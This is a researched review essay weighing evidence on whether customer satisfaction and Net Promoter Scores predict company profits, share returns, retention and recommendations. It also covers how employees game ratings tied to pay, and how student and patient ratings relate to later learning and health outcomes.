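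NPS did better in a more recent comparison, *Taking the measure of net promoter score* (Jaramillo, Deitz and colleagues, 2024). Satisfaction and NPS each predicted differences in companies' financial performance when tested separately, and satisfaction explained slightly more of the variation. This small advantage seems more believable than the large one Morgan and Rego found, because people answer the two questions so similarly.

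### The average across studies

Otto, Szymanski and Varadarajan (2020), in *Customer satisfaction and firm performance*, combined 251 correlations from 96 studies published between 1991 and 2017. They used only objective measures of performance, such as reported profit, and excluded managers' estimates of how well their companies were doing. The average correlation between satisfaction and performance was 0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.13.

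Companies with higher customer satisfaction perform better on average, but satisfaction explains only about 1% of the variation in performance. If two companies were picked at random, the one with higher customer satisfaction would perform better about 53% of the time.

The 251 correlations ranged from −0.59 to 0.99. Fifty-five were negative, and only half of the 192 positive ones were statistically significant. Otto and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of this spread reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular industry.

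These differences came partly from the outcome measured. The average correlation was 0.13 with profit and 0.11 with share prices, but −0.02 with market share, which is indistinguishable from zero. Timing mattered less. Satisfaction correlated with performance at 0.13 when measured in an earlier period and at 0.10 when measured in the same period, a difference that chance could explain. This is encouraging for forecasting, given that in the Dutch comparison of customer measures the relation with sales growth had mostly disappeared once the researchers looked ahead. The ACSI also gave results similar to those of other satisfaction surveys, so the evidence doesn't depend on a peculiarity of that index.

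Otto and colleagues also estimated that the correlation would be 0.35 under the most favourable conditions, which were share prices of companies outside retailing and satisfaction measured by top-box scores after a single transaction. They translate this into a 70% chance that the company with the higher satisfaction also has the higher share price. That conversion appears to be meant for comparing two separate groups. For two continuous measures, a correlation of 0.35 gives about 61%. The estimate is also a projection, made by adding together the conditions that had looked favourable in the same data, so new studies would probably find a lower correlation.

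The evidence for using top-box scores is mixed. Morgan and Rego found the average score more useful. Otto and colleagues found a stronger relation for top-box scores in one analysis, but no significant difference in a simpler one.

Even a dependable correlation between satisfaction and performance could have other causes. Companies that advertise heavily, for example, tend to have both more satisfied customers and better results. When Otto and colleagues controlled for advertising, research spending, and features of the company and its market, satisfaction was still positively related to performance, but only about half as strongly as advertising was.

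### The dispute over share returns

If satisfied customers make a company more valuable, its shares should cost more. But the ACSI publishes its scores, and under the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all public information. Someone who buys shares in well-liked companies should therefore earn only the usual return for the risk, unless other investors have underestimated what satisfaction is worth.

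Fornell and colleagues argued in 2006 that investors had done this. They first checked whether share prices moved on the day the index published new scores, and found no significant reaction across 161 announcements about 89 companies. Investors might already have known the news or might have ignored it, so the researchers then examined what two portfolios had earned.

One portfolio, which existed only on paper, bought companies whose scores were in the top 20% relative to their competitors and also above the national average. It held them for at least a year and sold them when they no longer qualified. From February 1997 to May 2003 it would have gained 40%, compared with 13% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The remaining 80% of companies gained about 20%. The rule was simple, but the researchers tested it on past data, and someone who already knows how share prices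 moved can usually find a rule that would have made money.

The other was a real fund, which began trading in April 2000. It bought shares in companies with high and rising scores, favouring those where satisfaction seemed to affect retention more than average. It also made small bets against companies with low and falling scores. By the end of 2004 it had gained 75%, while the S&P 500 had lost 19%.

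Fornell and colleagues reported in 2016 that $100 invested in the fund at its start had grown to about $618 by June 2014, compared with $131 for the S&P 500. The fund had beaten the index in 14 of 15 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the fund's lead because the S&P figure leaves out dividends, which at about 2% a year would have raised it to roughly $173.

Fornell owned both the fund and the satisfaction index, and one co-author was the index's director of research. Independent accountants audited the returns, so there is little reason to doubt them. It is harder to establish whether satisfaction explains them, because the managers did not follow a fixed formula for when to trade or how much to buy. Outsiders therefore can't separate the value of the scores from the managers' skill or luck.

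Jacobson and Mizik (2009), in *The Financial Markets and Customer Satisfaction*, tested the idea by using fixed rules to sort 104 companies into four portfolios, based on whether satisfaction was above or below the national average and whether it was rising or falling. They then calculated each portfolio's abnormal return from December 1996 to August 2006. An abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the return investors would expect given the portfolio's risks.

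Companies with high and rising satisfaction earned abnormal returns of 0.53% a month, which just missed significance at the 5% level. When Jacobson and Mizik divided the companies by sector, most of the effect seemed to come from ten computer and internet companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and eBay. In that group, companies with high and rising satisfaction earned abnormal returns of 2.7% a month. The equivalent returns were 0.17% for utilities and 0.45% for all other companies, neither of them significant. The data covered the internet boom and crash, so the returns may have had more to do with the sector than with satisfaction.

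Jacobson and Mizik also objected that a portfolio's risk changes when its companies change every few months, and a method that assumes constant risk can make that change look like skill. When they used daily data to let the risk vary, no portfolio had a significant abnormal return at the 5% level, including the portfolio of technology companies.

Fornell, Mithas and Morgeson (2009) replied in *The Economic and Statistical Significance of Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction* that 0.53% a month is 6.4% a year, more than at least 99% of large-company share funds had achieved. Without the technology companies and utilities, the annual figure was still 5.4%. They thought the test had too little statistical power to detect even a large effect.

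This is a fair criticism of treating the results as proof that there is no effect. The estimate for ordinary companies is 0.45% a month, or about 5% a year, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly −2% to +13% a year. Most investors would be delighted to beat the market by 5% a year, but ten years of data on these companies were not enough to distinguish that return from zero. The reply is a weaker defence of the original claim, because a large estimate with a wide margin of error may be due to luck.

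In their rejoinder, *Customer Satisfaction-Based Mispricing* (2009), Jacobson and Mizik complained that Fornell's team had barely addressed the results that allowed risk to vary. They also noticed that the team's new analysis left out about a quarter of the available data, because it began in May 2000 although the team's earlier paper portfolio had started in 1997. They found that the team had misread a simulation on statistical power, too. It showed that researchers would detect an abnormal return of 3% a year about 70% of the time, but the team had written in its reply that they would miss it about 70% of the time.

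Neither side denied that satisfaction is worth something to a company. Jacobson and Mizik stressed that investors might value it correctly, in which case satisfied customers would raise the share price without giving investors a chance to earn unusual returns. *The Stock Market's Pricing of Customer Satisfaction* (Ittner, Larcker and Taylor, 2009) found evidence for roughly this view. Satisfaction scores provided additional information about future operating income, and share prices responded quickly to large increases, but the scores did not predict long-run returns. Fornell and colleagues object that this study built its portfolios from changes in satisfaction and ignored the level, which their own theory treats as essential.

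The 2016 paper cited the fund's later success in reply to all these critics. It also suggested that investors might be slow to react because they seemed to ignore satisfaction until it affected profits, which then surprised them. The companies the fund bought beat analysts' earnings forecasts in 60% of quarters, compared with 49% for those it bet against. Some of the fund's abnormal return came from choosing profitable companies, whose shares tend to do well. When the researchers allowed for this, the abnormal return fell from 10.8% to 8.4% a year.

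They also ran a test in Britain, where a similar index covered 74 listed companies. Between 2007 and 2011, the half with higher satisfaction gained 59% and the other half gained 13%, while the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, lost 6%. The gap between the halves supports the theory. But the half with lower satisfaction also beat the market by 19 points, so something besides high satisfaction was raising returns. The researchers suggest this half did well because it was more sensitive to the market, and the market rose sharply after the financial crisis.

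The fund's record is too long and too good to dismiss, but it is only one fund, and the 15-year total includes the early years that prompted the argument. The evidence that satisfaction accompanies higher profits is stronger than the evidence that investors overlook this.

### When satisfaction and profit diverge

A company can please its customers and make less money, most simply by charging too little. Customers keep the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, and the company loses that revenue. Fornell and colleagues gave this in 2006 as one reason why investors might dislike news of rising satisfaction, especially where customers would find it hard to leave anyway. But raising prices is also risky. When Netflix raised its prices by 30% to 50% in 2011, its satisfaction score and share price both fell sharply.

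Better service also costs money. A hotel can please guests by hiring more receptionists, but each one shortens the queue by less than the previous one and still needs a salary. The trade-off is hardest in labour-intensive services, where satisfaction may rise only because each employee serves fewer people. A company already far ahead of its competitors may gain little from spending more on service.

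A company's average satisfaction can fall as its market share grows. A small maker of running shoes might have very satisfied customers because it designs only for serious runners. If it starts selling to people who want comfortable shoes for walking to work, its sales rise, but many of the new customers will find the shoes less suitable than the runners did. Average satisfaction then falls even if the runners are as satisfied as before. Profit can also fall as share grows, because the company may have cut prices or advertised heavily to attract the new customers.

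Otto and colleagues found almost no average correlation between satisfaction and market share. This may be because satisfaction helps a company grow but growth lowers its satisfaction score, so the two effects partly cancel out.

The score can also rise because unhappy customers leave. Suppose 70 customers give a company 80 out of 100 and 30 give it 50, for an average of 71. If 20 of the unhappy customers leave, the average rises to about 76, although nobody is happier and the company has lost a fifth of its customers. Fornell and colleagues note that this is more likely in competitive markets, where leaving is easy. Satisfaction ought to matter most in those same markets.

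Accounting rules can make satisfaction and profit diverge for a year or more. Companies usually have to record spending on customer service as an immediate cost, even if the benefit comes later. A company that trains its staff may therefore report lower profit this year and keep more customers next year. A company that dismisses half its call centre staff can report higher profit straight away, before it loses the customers who can no longer get through.

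## Whether satisfied customers stay, spend and recommend

In studies that surveyed individual customers and later checked what the same people did, satisfied customers stayed with the company and recommended it more often than others, usually by modest margins. These studies are more direct evidence than company-level data, because sales and profit also depend on prices, products and competitors. However, a company's own sales records have been much better than the recommendation question at predicting how much a customer will spend.

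### Who stays

In the Dutch study by de Haan and colleagues, 6,649 people answered an online survey in September 2010 about service firms they used. Some rated more than one, giving 8,924 evaluations of 93 firms in 18 industries, from banks to holiday parks. In November 2012 the researchers asked the same people whether they were still customers. They got answers for 1,375 of the evaluations, and in 370 of those (26.9%) the customer had left.

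The researchers first used age, sex, income and time as a customer to predict who would stay. They then added each survey measure in turn. Top-2-box satisfaction improved the predictions most, but only negligibly more than NPS. They calculated that top-2-box satisfaction had a 49.6% chance of being the best of the five measures they tried, and NPS a 49.1% chance. Both did better than the full scales they came from.

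Customer effort was the worst predictor. Even among the 282 customers in the follow-up who had made a request, a model that included effort did worse than one with the background facts alone, after a penalty for the extra complexity. Dixon and colleagues' more favourable result concerned only customers' intentions. The Dutch group is too small to prove that effort is useless, but the other four measures all did better on the same customers.

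How long a customer had been with the firm correlated 0.20 with staying, slightly more than any survey answer did. Many firms already have this information for every customer.

Differences in satisfaction between firms mattered more than differences between customers of the same firm. If a typical customer has a 73% chance of staying, the model implies a chance of roughly 77% for a customer one point more satisfied than the firm's average. For a typical customer of a firm whose average is one point above its industry's, the chance is roughly 91%, though anything from 78% to 97% would be compatible with the data. Few firms are likely to score a whole point above their industry's average.

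Across industries, satisfaction was not significantly related to retention. Banks had the second-lowest average satisfaction of the 18 industries but the highest retention, at 89%. Petrol stations had above-average satisfaction but kept only 47% of their customers. Changing banks takes paperwork, while drivers can easily go to a different petrol station. *How Procedural, Financial and Relational Switching Costs Affect Customer Satisfaction*, a meta-analysis covering more than 133,000 customers, found that satisfaction was less strongly linked to buying again when switching took effort or meant giving up a relationship. This supports Reichheld's doubts about retention as a sign of loyalty.

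De Haan and colleagues also looked for the best measure in each industry. Top-2-box satisfaction came first for online shops, for example, and NPS for holiday parks. These rankings deserve little weight, because the researchers tested five measures in each of 18 industries, with only 51 to 135 evaluations per industry. The retention figures also rely on customers' own reports, which is a weakness because people may be less sure whether they are still "customers" of a petrol station than of a bank.

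### Finding customers at risk

The correlation of 0.18 between top-2-box satisfaction and staying, though low, can be useful for deciding which customers to contact. A manager who can telephone only a tenth of the firm's customers needs to find the tenth with the most people about to leave, which doesn't require knowing what each customer will do.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by building their models on two-thirds of the evaluations and predicting retention in the remaining third. A model can fit the quirks of the data used to build it, and this test exposes that. They reported three figures for each model:

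| Model | Gini coefficient | Top-decile lift | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts only | 0.130 | 1.39 | 53.6% |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 0.141 | 1.65 | 58.8% |
| Top-2-box satisfaction | 0.167 | 1.80 | 65.1% |
| NPS grouping | 0.159 | 2.24 | 55.7% |
| Recommendation answer, 0 to 10 | 0.153 | 1.98 | 57.7% |
| Customer effort | 0.141 | 1.65 | 55.0% |

The Gini coefficient measures how well a model ranks customers by their risk of leaving, with 0 for a random order. About 60% of the time, a model with a coefficient of 0.167 gives a higher risk to a customer who leaves than to one who stays.

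The hit rate is the share of customers for whom the model correctly predicted staying or leaving. The best hit rate was 65.1%, while predicting that every customer would stay would be right about 73% of the time. That prediction would identify none of the customers who leave, so the hit rate is a poor guide when most customers stay.

Top-decile lift is the most relevant figure for the manager with a budget for phoning customers. It is the leaving rate among the 10% of customers the model rates most likely to leave, divided by the leaving rate among all customers. If 26.9% of all customers leave, a lift of 2.24 means about 60% of the flagged customers leave. When the model uses only the background facts, about 37% of the flagged customers leave.

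Suppose a firm with 100,000 customers calls 10,000 of them at €5 a call, which costs €50,000. The calls persuade one in ten would-be leavers to stay, and each customer who stays is worth €100. If the firm calls people at random, it reaches 2,690 leavers and recovers about €27,000. If it ranks customers with the background facts, it recovers about €37,000, which is still a loss. A ranking with a lift of 2.24 reaches 2.24 times as many leavers as random calling, or about 6,000, and recovers about €60,000, which more than covers the cost. Four in ten of the people called would have stayed anyway, but this matters little because each call costs only €5.

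A real firm would probably do less well than this. The Dutch figures pool customers of 93 firms, so some of the accuracy comes from distinguishing weak firms from strong ones, which doesn't help one firm rank its own customers. The customers most likely to leave may also be the hardest to persuade to stay.

The differences between the survey measures are also unreliable. The test data contained about 458 evaluations, so the tenth that each model rated riskiest was about 46 people. The NPS model's group would have included about 28 people who left and the top-2-box model's about 22, a difference of only five or six.

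The same caution applies to the gains from combining measures. Top-2-box satisfaction and NPS together gave the best ranking of all customers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.186. Top-2-box satisfaction and effort together gave the highest lift, 2.27, compared with 1.80 for top-2-box satisfaction alone, and de Haan and colleagues conclude that effort is useful alongside a satisfaction question. But NPS alone had a lift of 2.24, and no combination beat the hit rate of top-2-box satisfaction. Asking more than one question makes sense because questions are easy to add, but these data can't show which pair is best.

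### Who spends more

Retention rates give the same weight to a customer who spends €10 a year as to one who spends €10,000. Supporters of NPS say promoters are also worth more money. Bain's *A company's promoters are worth thousands more than detractors* cites Reichheld's estimate that an affluent promoter is worth $9,500 more to a bank than a similarly wealthy detractor. Even if the estimate is right, a bank wouldn't necessarily gain $9,500 by turning a detractor into a promoter. People who keep most of their money at one bank may have chosen it because they already liked it.

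*Are Promoters Valuable Customers?* (Mecredy, Wright and Feetham, 2018), a study in New Zealand, matched the recommendation scores of 2,785 business customers of one company with their spending records. Promoters spent more in the year of the survey, but they were a minor and inconsistent source of later growth in spending. Most of that growth came from a general increase across all customers.

*Can alternative metrics provide new insights from Net-Promoter data?* (Mecredy, 2016), a master's thesis using the same customers, compared each customer's score with their spending in the same year. The correlation was −0.05 in 2011, 0.15 in 2012, 0.32 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Mecredy also predicted the next year's spending from current spending and whether the customer was a promoter, a passive or a detractor. On a common scale, current spending had a weight of about 0.5 in each of three years.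 The NPS grouping had weights of 0.07, 0.05 and 0.15, and only the last was statistically significant.

One likely reason is that promoters who already buy everything they need from the company have little room to spend more. The company was also close to a monopoly, and NPS might predict spending better in a more competitive market.

The thesis also shows that yearly averages can mislead. Over four years, the company's NPS and its customers' average spending had a correlation of −0.96, and Mecredy concluded that promoters spent less than detractors. But the data on individual customers show that promoters spent more in three of the four years. The negative correlation comes largely from 2011, when NPS was unusually low and spending was unusually high.

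In a second 2007 paper, *The Value of Different Customer Satisfaction and Loyalty Metrics*, Keiningham and colleagues tested the recommendation question on a larger group. They followed more than 8,000 American customers of banks, large retailers and internet providers for two years. They measured retention, recommendations and share of wallet, which is the proportion of a customer's spending in a category that goes to one company. Share of wallet can reveal when customers move their spending elsewhere without formally leaving, such as when someone keeps an old bank account open but has their salary paid into a new one.

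A model with several survey measures predicted customers' later retention and recommendations better than willingness to recommend did on its own. Zaki and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *The Fallacy of the Net Promoter Score*, using data from a large firm that sells to other businesses. NPS was very poor at predicting which of the firm's clients would be loyal in a later year.

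### Who recommends

The recommendation question ought to predict recommendations better than anything else, since it asks about them directly. Still, *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and their Behavior* (Morwitz, 2014), a review of 60 years of research, found that intentions to buy predict sales only imperfectly. An intention to recommend may be even harder to act on, because someone else has to bring up the subject. A customer who is delighted with a vacuum cleaner can go years without anyone asking about one.

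The most favourable evidence comes from *Does the Net Promoter Score Predict Recommendations?*, in which Sauro and Lewis surveyed 390 users of eight American online grocery services. One to two months later, 320 of them answered a second survey about what they had done in the past month. Of the promoters, 58% said they had recommended the service, compared with 14% of the detractors. Promoters' estimates of their spending were also $99 (57%) higher than detractors' estimates. Scores had a correlation of 0.35 with recommending and 0.24 with the amount spent. But all the outcomes were self-reported, and Sauro and Lewis expect people who like a brand to overstate how often they recommend it.

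According to the review *The Net Promoter Score*, Keiningham and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between willingness to recommend and later recommendations, but asking people which brand they preferred predicted recommendations roughly as well. In a 2007 study by Kumar and colleagues, most people who said they were very likely to recommend a company did not go on to do so.

Airbnb, the home rental company, compared its customers' scores with their later behavior and found that those who gave higher scores generally made more referrals and bookings (InfoQ, 2016). But promoters made referrals at a rate only 4% higher than detractors, and once Airbnb's analysts accounted for other information, NPS did not significantly improve their forecasts of who would book again within a year. The analysts also found that grouping customers into promoters and detractors lost useful information,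 whereas grouping had helped in the Dutch study.

A 4% difference is hard to reconcile with the fourfold difference among grocery shoppers. Overstatement probably explains some of the gap. The studies may also have counted different things, because a company can record a referral made through its website but not one made in conversation. Jaramillo and colleagues found that NPS matched reported word of mouth in most but not all product categories, so the type of product may matter too.

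Calling low scorers "detractors" is misleading. In a 2011 study by Romaniuk, Nguyen and East, 95% of people who said they wouldn't recommend a brand did not recommend it, but they didn't criticise it either. A low score seems to predict that a customer will say nothing about the brand. That is still a loss for a company hoping for recommendations, but a silent customer does much less harm than one who warns other people away.

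### The same score from different people

Two people who give the same rating may behave differently because they use the scale differently, so that one person's 8 expresses less satisfaction than the other's. Or they may be equally satisfied but need different amounts of satisfaction to buy again. A driver who loves trying new cars might switch brands after a very good experience, while one who hates car showrooms might stay after a mediocre one.

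A study of 100,040 car customers found that, at the same level of rated satisfaction, customers with different characteristics bought the same brand again at systematically different rates. The distortion from how people used the rating scale also varied between groups, and in one group it was so large that satisfaction ratings had no correlation with buying again. The relation between satisfaction and intending to buy again had a different shape from the relation with actually doing so, so a company that sets its satisfaction targets by studying intentions may aim for the wrong level.

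Culture can also affect recommendation scores. The review describes a 2016 study by Seth and colleagues in which Asian respondents tended to give low scores even when they were highly satisfied, because they feared that a bad recommendation would damage a friendship. A multinational company that ranked its national branches by NPS might therefore penalize managers for cultural differences in how customers answer. However, Jaramillo and colleagues found that people in different demographic groups answered the NPS question in comparable ways, so the problem may not arise in every comparison.

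Comparing each customer's rating with their own earlier ratings avoids much of this difficulty. A 6 from someone who has always given 9 may be more worrying than a 5 from someone who has never given more than 5.

### The effect of being asked

Answering a survey can change what people do next. In one experiment, researchers asked some students whether they intended to exercise, and two months later 26% of them reported exercising, compared with 14% of students who had not been asked. Other research has found that customers are more likely to buy again after being asked whether they intend to.

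Surveying customers can make their answers look more predictive than they are. A question about buying again may prompt people who like a company to act on a feeling they would otherwise have forgotten, so their behaviour matches their answers more closely than it would have without the survey.

To measure the distortion, researchers need to know how customers behave when nobody surveys them. Chandon, Morwitz and Reinartz (2005) developed a two-stage method in *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?*. They first used survey answers to work out how people's characteristics related to their intentions, then estimated the intentions of similar people who had not taken the survey. Next, they compared how closely intentions matched later behaviour in the two groups. If the match is closer among surveyed people, the survey has strengthened it. In an article for MarketingProfs, they write that the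 problem also affects measures of satisfaction and advise companies to leave a random group of customers unsurveyed as a comparison.

The Dutch and grocery studies had no such comparison group for their retention and recommendation results. Being surveyed probably didn't affect the Dutch results much, because one survey is unlikely to change whether someone leaves a bank two years later. It is more likely to have affected the grocery results, because participants had answered a question about recommending the service only a month or two before reporting whether they had done so.

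### Who answers

A survey also provides no direct information about the people who ignore it. De Haan and colleagues had everyone's answers to a first survey, so they could compare the people who returned for the second survey two years later with those who did not. The two groups had been about equally satisfied, averaging 5.14 and 5.11 out of 7. But the people who returned were older and more often men, and had been customers for longer. They had also been more willing to recommend the firms, with an NPS of −24 compared with −30 for the others.

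The difference is large enough to mislead a company that keeps surveying the same panel. The NPS of everyone in the first survey was about −29. A company that recalculated the score using only the people who came back would see a rise of five points even if nobody had changed their mind. Recruiting new members regularly would reduce this drift.

A harder problem is that people who have left a firm may be less willing to answer questions about it. The researchers couldn't observe this, so they estimated it with a statistical model of who took part in the follow-up. The model used whether people had also answered a survey in 2011, because those who had were more likely to take part in 2012 (25.5% compared with 14.5%) but no more likely to have stayed with their firms. The researchers found no significant bias in the link between the scores and retention, but a method that relies on a single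 factor like this could miss a moderate bias.

Missing answers not only bias survey results but also limit a company's ability to find customers at risk of leaving. If 15% of its 100,000 customers respond, it can use survey scores to rank only those 15,000. Surveys sent by email or shown inside an app are especially likely to miss people who have stopped opening the emails or using the app, many of whom may already be leaving. To find them, the company has to check its own records for signs such as falling purchases or a long gap since the last visit.

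## What happens when people are paid or judged by ratings

Researchers or survey firms collected most of the ratings described so far, so employees had little chance to influence the answers. Many companies run their own surveys and tie pay to the results. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Best Buy and American Express used NPS to set employee bonuses (reposted in Low, 2019). Auditors check a company's sales and profit, but usually nobody outside the company checks its NPS. Employees can raise their scores by giving better service, or by influencing which customers answer and what they say.

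Universities and hospitals also use ratings to judge people's work. Researchers there can check whether the people who gave high ratings were better off later, which company surveys rarely cover.

### Asking for tens

Markey and Reichheld, in *Net Promoter®, Pay and Predictable (but Unintended) Consequences*, describe how companies usually come to link pay to the Net Promoter Score (NPS). An executive decides to make customer loyalty a priority, sets an NPS target and ties bonuses to it, reasoning that people's incentives should reflect any real priority.

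Some employees then ask customers for a 10. In *Net Promoter 3.0* (Harvard Business Review, 2021), Reichheld and two colleagues complain about staff who say they will lose their jobs without a 10, businesses that offer free oil changes in return for one, and companies that never survey customers whose claims they have denied. In *Dangers of linking pay to customer feedback*, also in Harvard Business Review, Rob Markey of Bain adds that some employees "bury" unhappy customers by recording the wrong contact details or marking them as unwilling to take surveys. Some branches of Enterprise, the car rental company, were rumoured to change a digit or two in unhappy customers' phone numbers. Enterprise calls this "speeding" and treats it as grounds for dismissal, which suggests that the rumour had some basis.

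There is good evidence that companies tie pay to NPS, but the evidence of gaming is mostly anecdotal. Bain & Company's *Your best employees work for love not money* describes a sales representative who begged for the top score. In American Banker's *When bankers lobby customers for praise customer service loses*, a columnist recalls staff asking for perfect marks after a stay that was merely fine, because nothing less counted in their contest. Such stories show that gaming happens, but not how often or how many points it adds. Many of them come from Bain's consultants, who may prefer to blame the score's poor reputation on misuse.

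Gaming could distort scores a great deal. If a company has 50% promoters and 30% detractors, and its staff keep half the detractors out of the survey, its NPS rises from 20 to 41. By Reichheld's rule that 12 extra points go with a doubling of the growth rate, a rise this large would go with more than double the growth, even though the company treats its customers no better. Gaming may also put off honest respondents. A speaker on Bain & Company's podcast says people stop giving feedback when they think a company is manipulating it.

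Bain & Company's *10s are good* blames managers when employees beg customers for high scores, and says the managers' first mistake is linking frontline pay to survey scores. But Bain doesn't rule out such links. Markey's *Before you link pay to customer feedback* sets five preconditions for them and warns that companies will still have to guard against begging and manipulated samples.

Call centre staff at St. George, a subsidiary of the Australian bank Westpac, doubted that they could affect the score, since many complaints concerned products and policies they didn't control. According to Bain & Company, Westpac therefore began by encouraging them to collect as many surveys as possible, and added NPS to their incentive pay only after a year. Staff have a reason to leave out unhappy customers once the score affects their pay, but not while they are rewarded only for the number of surveys.

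### Reichheld's alternative

Reichheld and his colleagues proposed a companion to NPS called earned growth, which companies calculate from their accounts instead of a survey. According to WARC's *Beyond NPS*, it combines revenue from returning customers with revenue from new customers who came through referrals. Suppose a company's revenue last year was €100 million. This year the same customers spend €95 million and new customers spend €20 million, including €12 million from referrals. Total revenue has grown by 15%, but earned growth is only 7%. The other 8 points came from new customers the company attracted in other ways, such as advertising.

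Revenue from returning customers is much harder to manipulate than a survey score, because it comes from a company's accounts and staff can't raise it by asking for a better rating. Referrals are easier to manipulate because, according to the consultancy Beyond Philosophy, Bain has been identifying them with a survey question that asks new customers for the main reason they chose the company.

Earned growth can also rise for reasons that have little to do with loyalty. A company that raises prices for customers who can't easily leave will take more revenue from them, at least for a while. And because earned growth is part of the revenue growth that NPS was meant to forecast, managers who use it learn how well the company did last year but lose the early warning that made a survey attractive.

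### Student ratings and later learning

Many American universities consider student evaluations when deciding which professors to promote. It is hard to check whether students learn the most from the best-rated professors, because students usually choose their professors, and professors often set and mark their own exams. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) avoided both problems by studying the US Air Force Academy.

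The academy randomly assigned students to sections of its compulsory courses. Carrell and West had records for 10,534 of these students from 2000 to 2007. All students in introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and took the same exam. The professors split the marking by question, each marking a different question for all students. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, physics and engineering, even if they had done badly in calculus.

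Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses. Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding results by about 5% of a standard deviation. The professors whose students did best in calculus were generally not those whose students did best later.

Students gave higher ratings to professors who improved their calculus results (a rank correlation of 0.36) and lower ratings to those who improved their later results (−0.31). The pattern held for all six evaluation questions Carrell and West reported, including one about how much students had learned. The professor who ranked last for improving later results ranked sixth in the evaluations.

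Teaching to the test could explain this. Professors saw the calculus exam in advance, and students of the less experienced ones did better in calculus but worse later. Perhaps these professors kept closely to the exam material while experienced colleagues taught a broader course. Carrell and West also suggest that students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards, in which case their professors would deserve little credit for the later results.

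The conflict between early and later results may also be weaker than the rankings suggest. Carrell and West found a correlation of −0.68 when they ranked professors on both, but their model's direct estimate of the relation implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which was not statistically significant. The negative relation between ratings and later results relies on the same estimates for individual professors as the rankings do, and it was significant at the 5% level for only three of the six questions. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered science courses as well as mathematics, Carrell and West reached a milder conclusion, calling evaluations "poor predictors" of later results.

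Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar reversal at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed students who entered in 1998 and were randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. Classes in the same course shared a syllabus and, within each degree programme, an exam. The researchers measured teachers' effectiveness by how well their students did in later courses.

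In the 2011 version of the paper, Braga and colleagues report that a teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got high grades in the current course received better ratings. Generous marking could explain some of that, because Bocconi's teachers marked their own students' papers, although students filled in the evaluations before the exam.

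The two teams worked independently and reached much the same result, in different countries and with different kinds of student. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the results just reflect which students chose which teachers. But each team studied a single institution, and other researchers have reached less dramatic conclusions. *Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness*, by Boring, Ottoboni and Stark, uses a natural experiment in France, where first-year students could not choose their individual instructors. The problem described in its title is less serious than ratings that fall as effectiveness rises.

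### Random error and the wrong incentive

Students at Bocconi gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. This is unfair to a teacher who is evaluated on a wet day, but the weather affects good and bad teachers alike. The university can reduce the error by averaging ratings from many classes, and teachers can't gain more from the weather by teaching worse.

Ratings that depend on how hard students have to work are more harmful. Braga and colleagues suggest that effective teachers demand more effort, which students dislike, especially weaker ones, while much of the benefit comes only in later courses. In support of this, they found that ratings matched effectiveness more closely in classes with more high-ability students. If the theory is right, averaging more ratings won't help, because it will only identify the least demanding teachers more reliably. Teachers could also raise their ratings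 by asking less of their students.

In the Air Force figures, calculus professors' ratings had a correlation of −0.31 with how well they prepared students for later courses. At that correlation, a professor with above-average ratings has about a 40% chance of being above average at preparing students, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. By this measure, an academy that promoted its best-rated calculus professors would do worse than one that promoted them at random.

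Michele Pellizzari has argued that evaluations may encourage the opposite of good teaching, according to a public radio report (WUTC, 2014). This is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The universities randomly assigned students to teachers, but they didn't randomly vary how much the evaluations counted towards a teacher's pay or promotion. The results show which teachers students rated highly, but they don't show whether any teachers changed their teaching to please students.

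### Patient satisfaction and mortality

Patient ratings affect how much American hospitals are paid. In the 2014 fiscal year, patient surveys made up 30% of the performance score in a federal hospital payment programme, according to a presentation by the health researcher Ron Hays. Some health plans also use satisfaction surveys to set doctors' incentive pay.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about this practice. It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had recently seen a doctor. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care overall from 0 to 10. The researchers divided patients into four equal groups by satisfaction and compared the groups' use of healthcare in the following year. They also tracked deaths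 among 36,428 of the patients for an average of 3.9 years.

The most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8% more on healthcare than the least satisfied quarter, and 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of being admitted to a hospital were 12% higher, and their death rate was 26% higher (95% confidence interval: 5% to 53%). If 3.8% of the least satisfied patients had died during the study, about 4.8% of similar patients in the most satisfied group would have died. The comparison adjusted for factors including age, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-rated health and previous use of healthcare.

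Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients ask for tests and drugs they don't need, and that doctors please them by agreeing. The patients then suffer side effects or further unnecessary treatment. A doctor worried about ratings might also avoid uncomfortable subjects, such as a patient's drug use.

Serious illness might explain both the higher satisfaction and the higher death rate, because seriously ill patients may get more attention from their doctors and appreciate it. Fenton and colleagues reported that the most satisfied patients were in better health on average. When they excluded people who had both poor self-rated health and at least three chronic diseases, the difference in death rates grew to 44%. This counts against the simplest version of the illness explanation, but a survey can easily miss how ill someone is.

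The size of the effect is also suspicious. In a commentary quoted in the MetaFilter post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the 26% excess in deaths was much larger than the 12% excess in hospital admissions. If extra treatment was killing patients, one might expect the difference in treatment to be larger than the difference in deaths.

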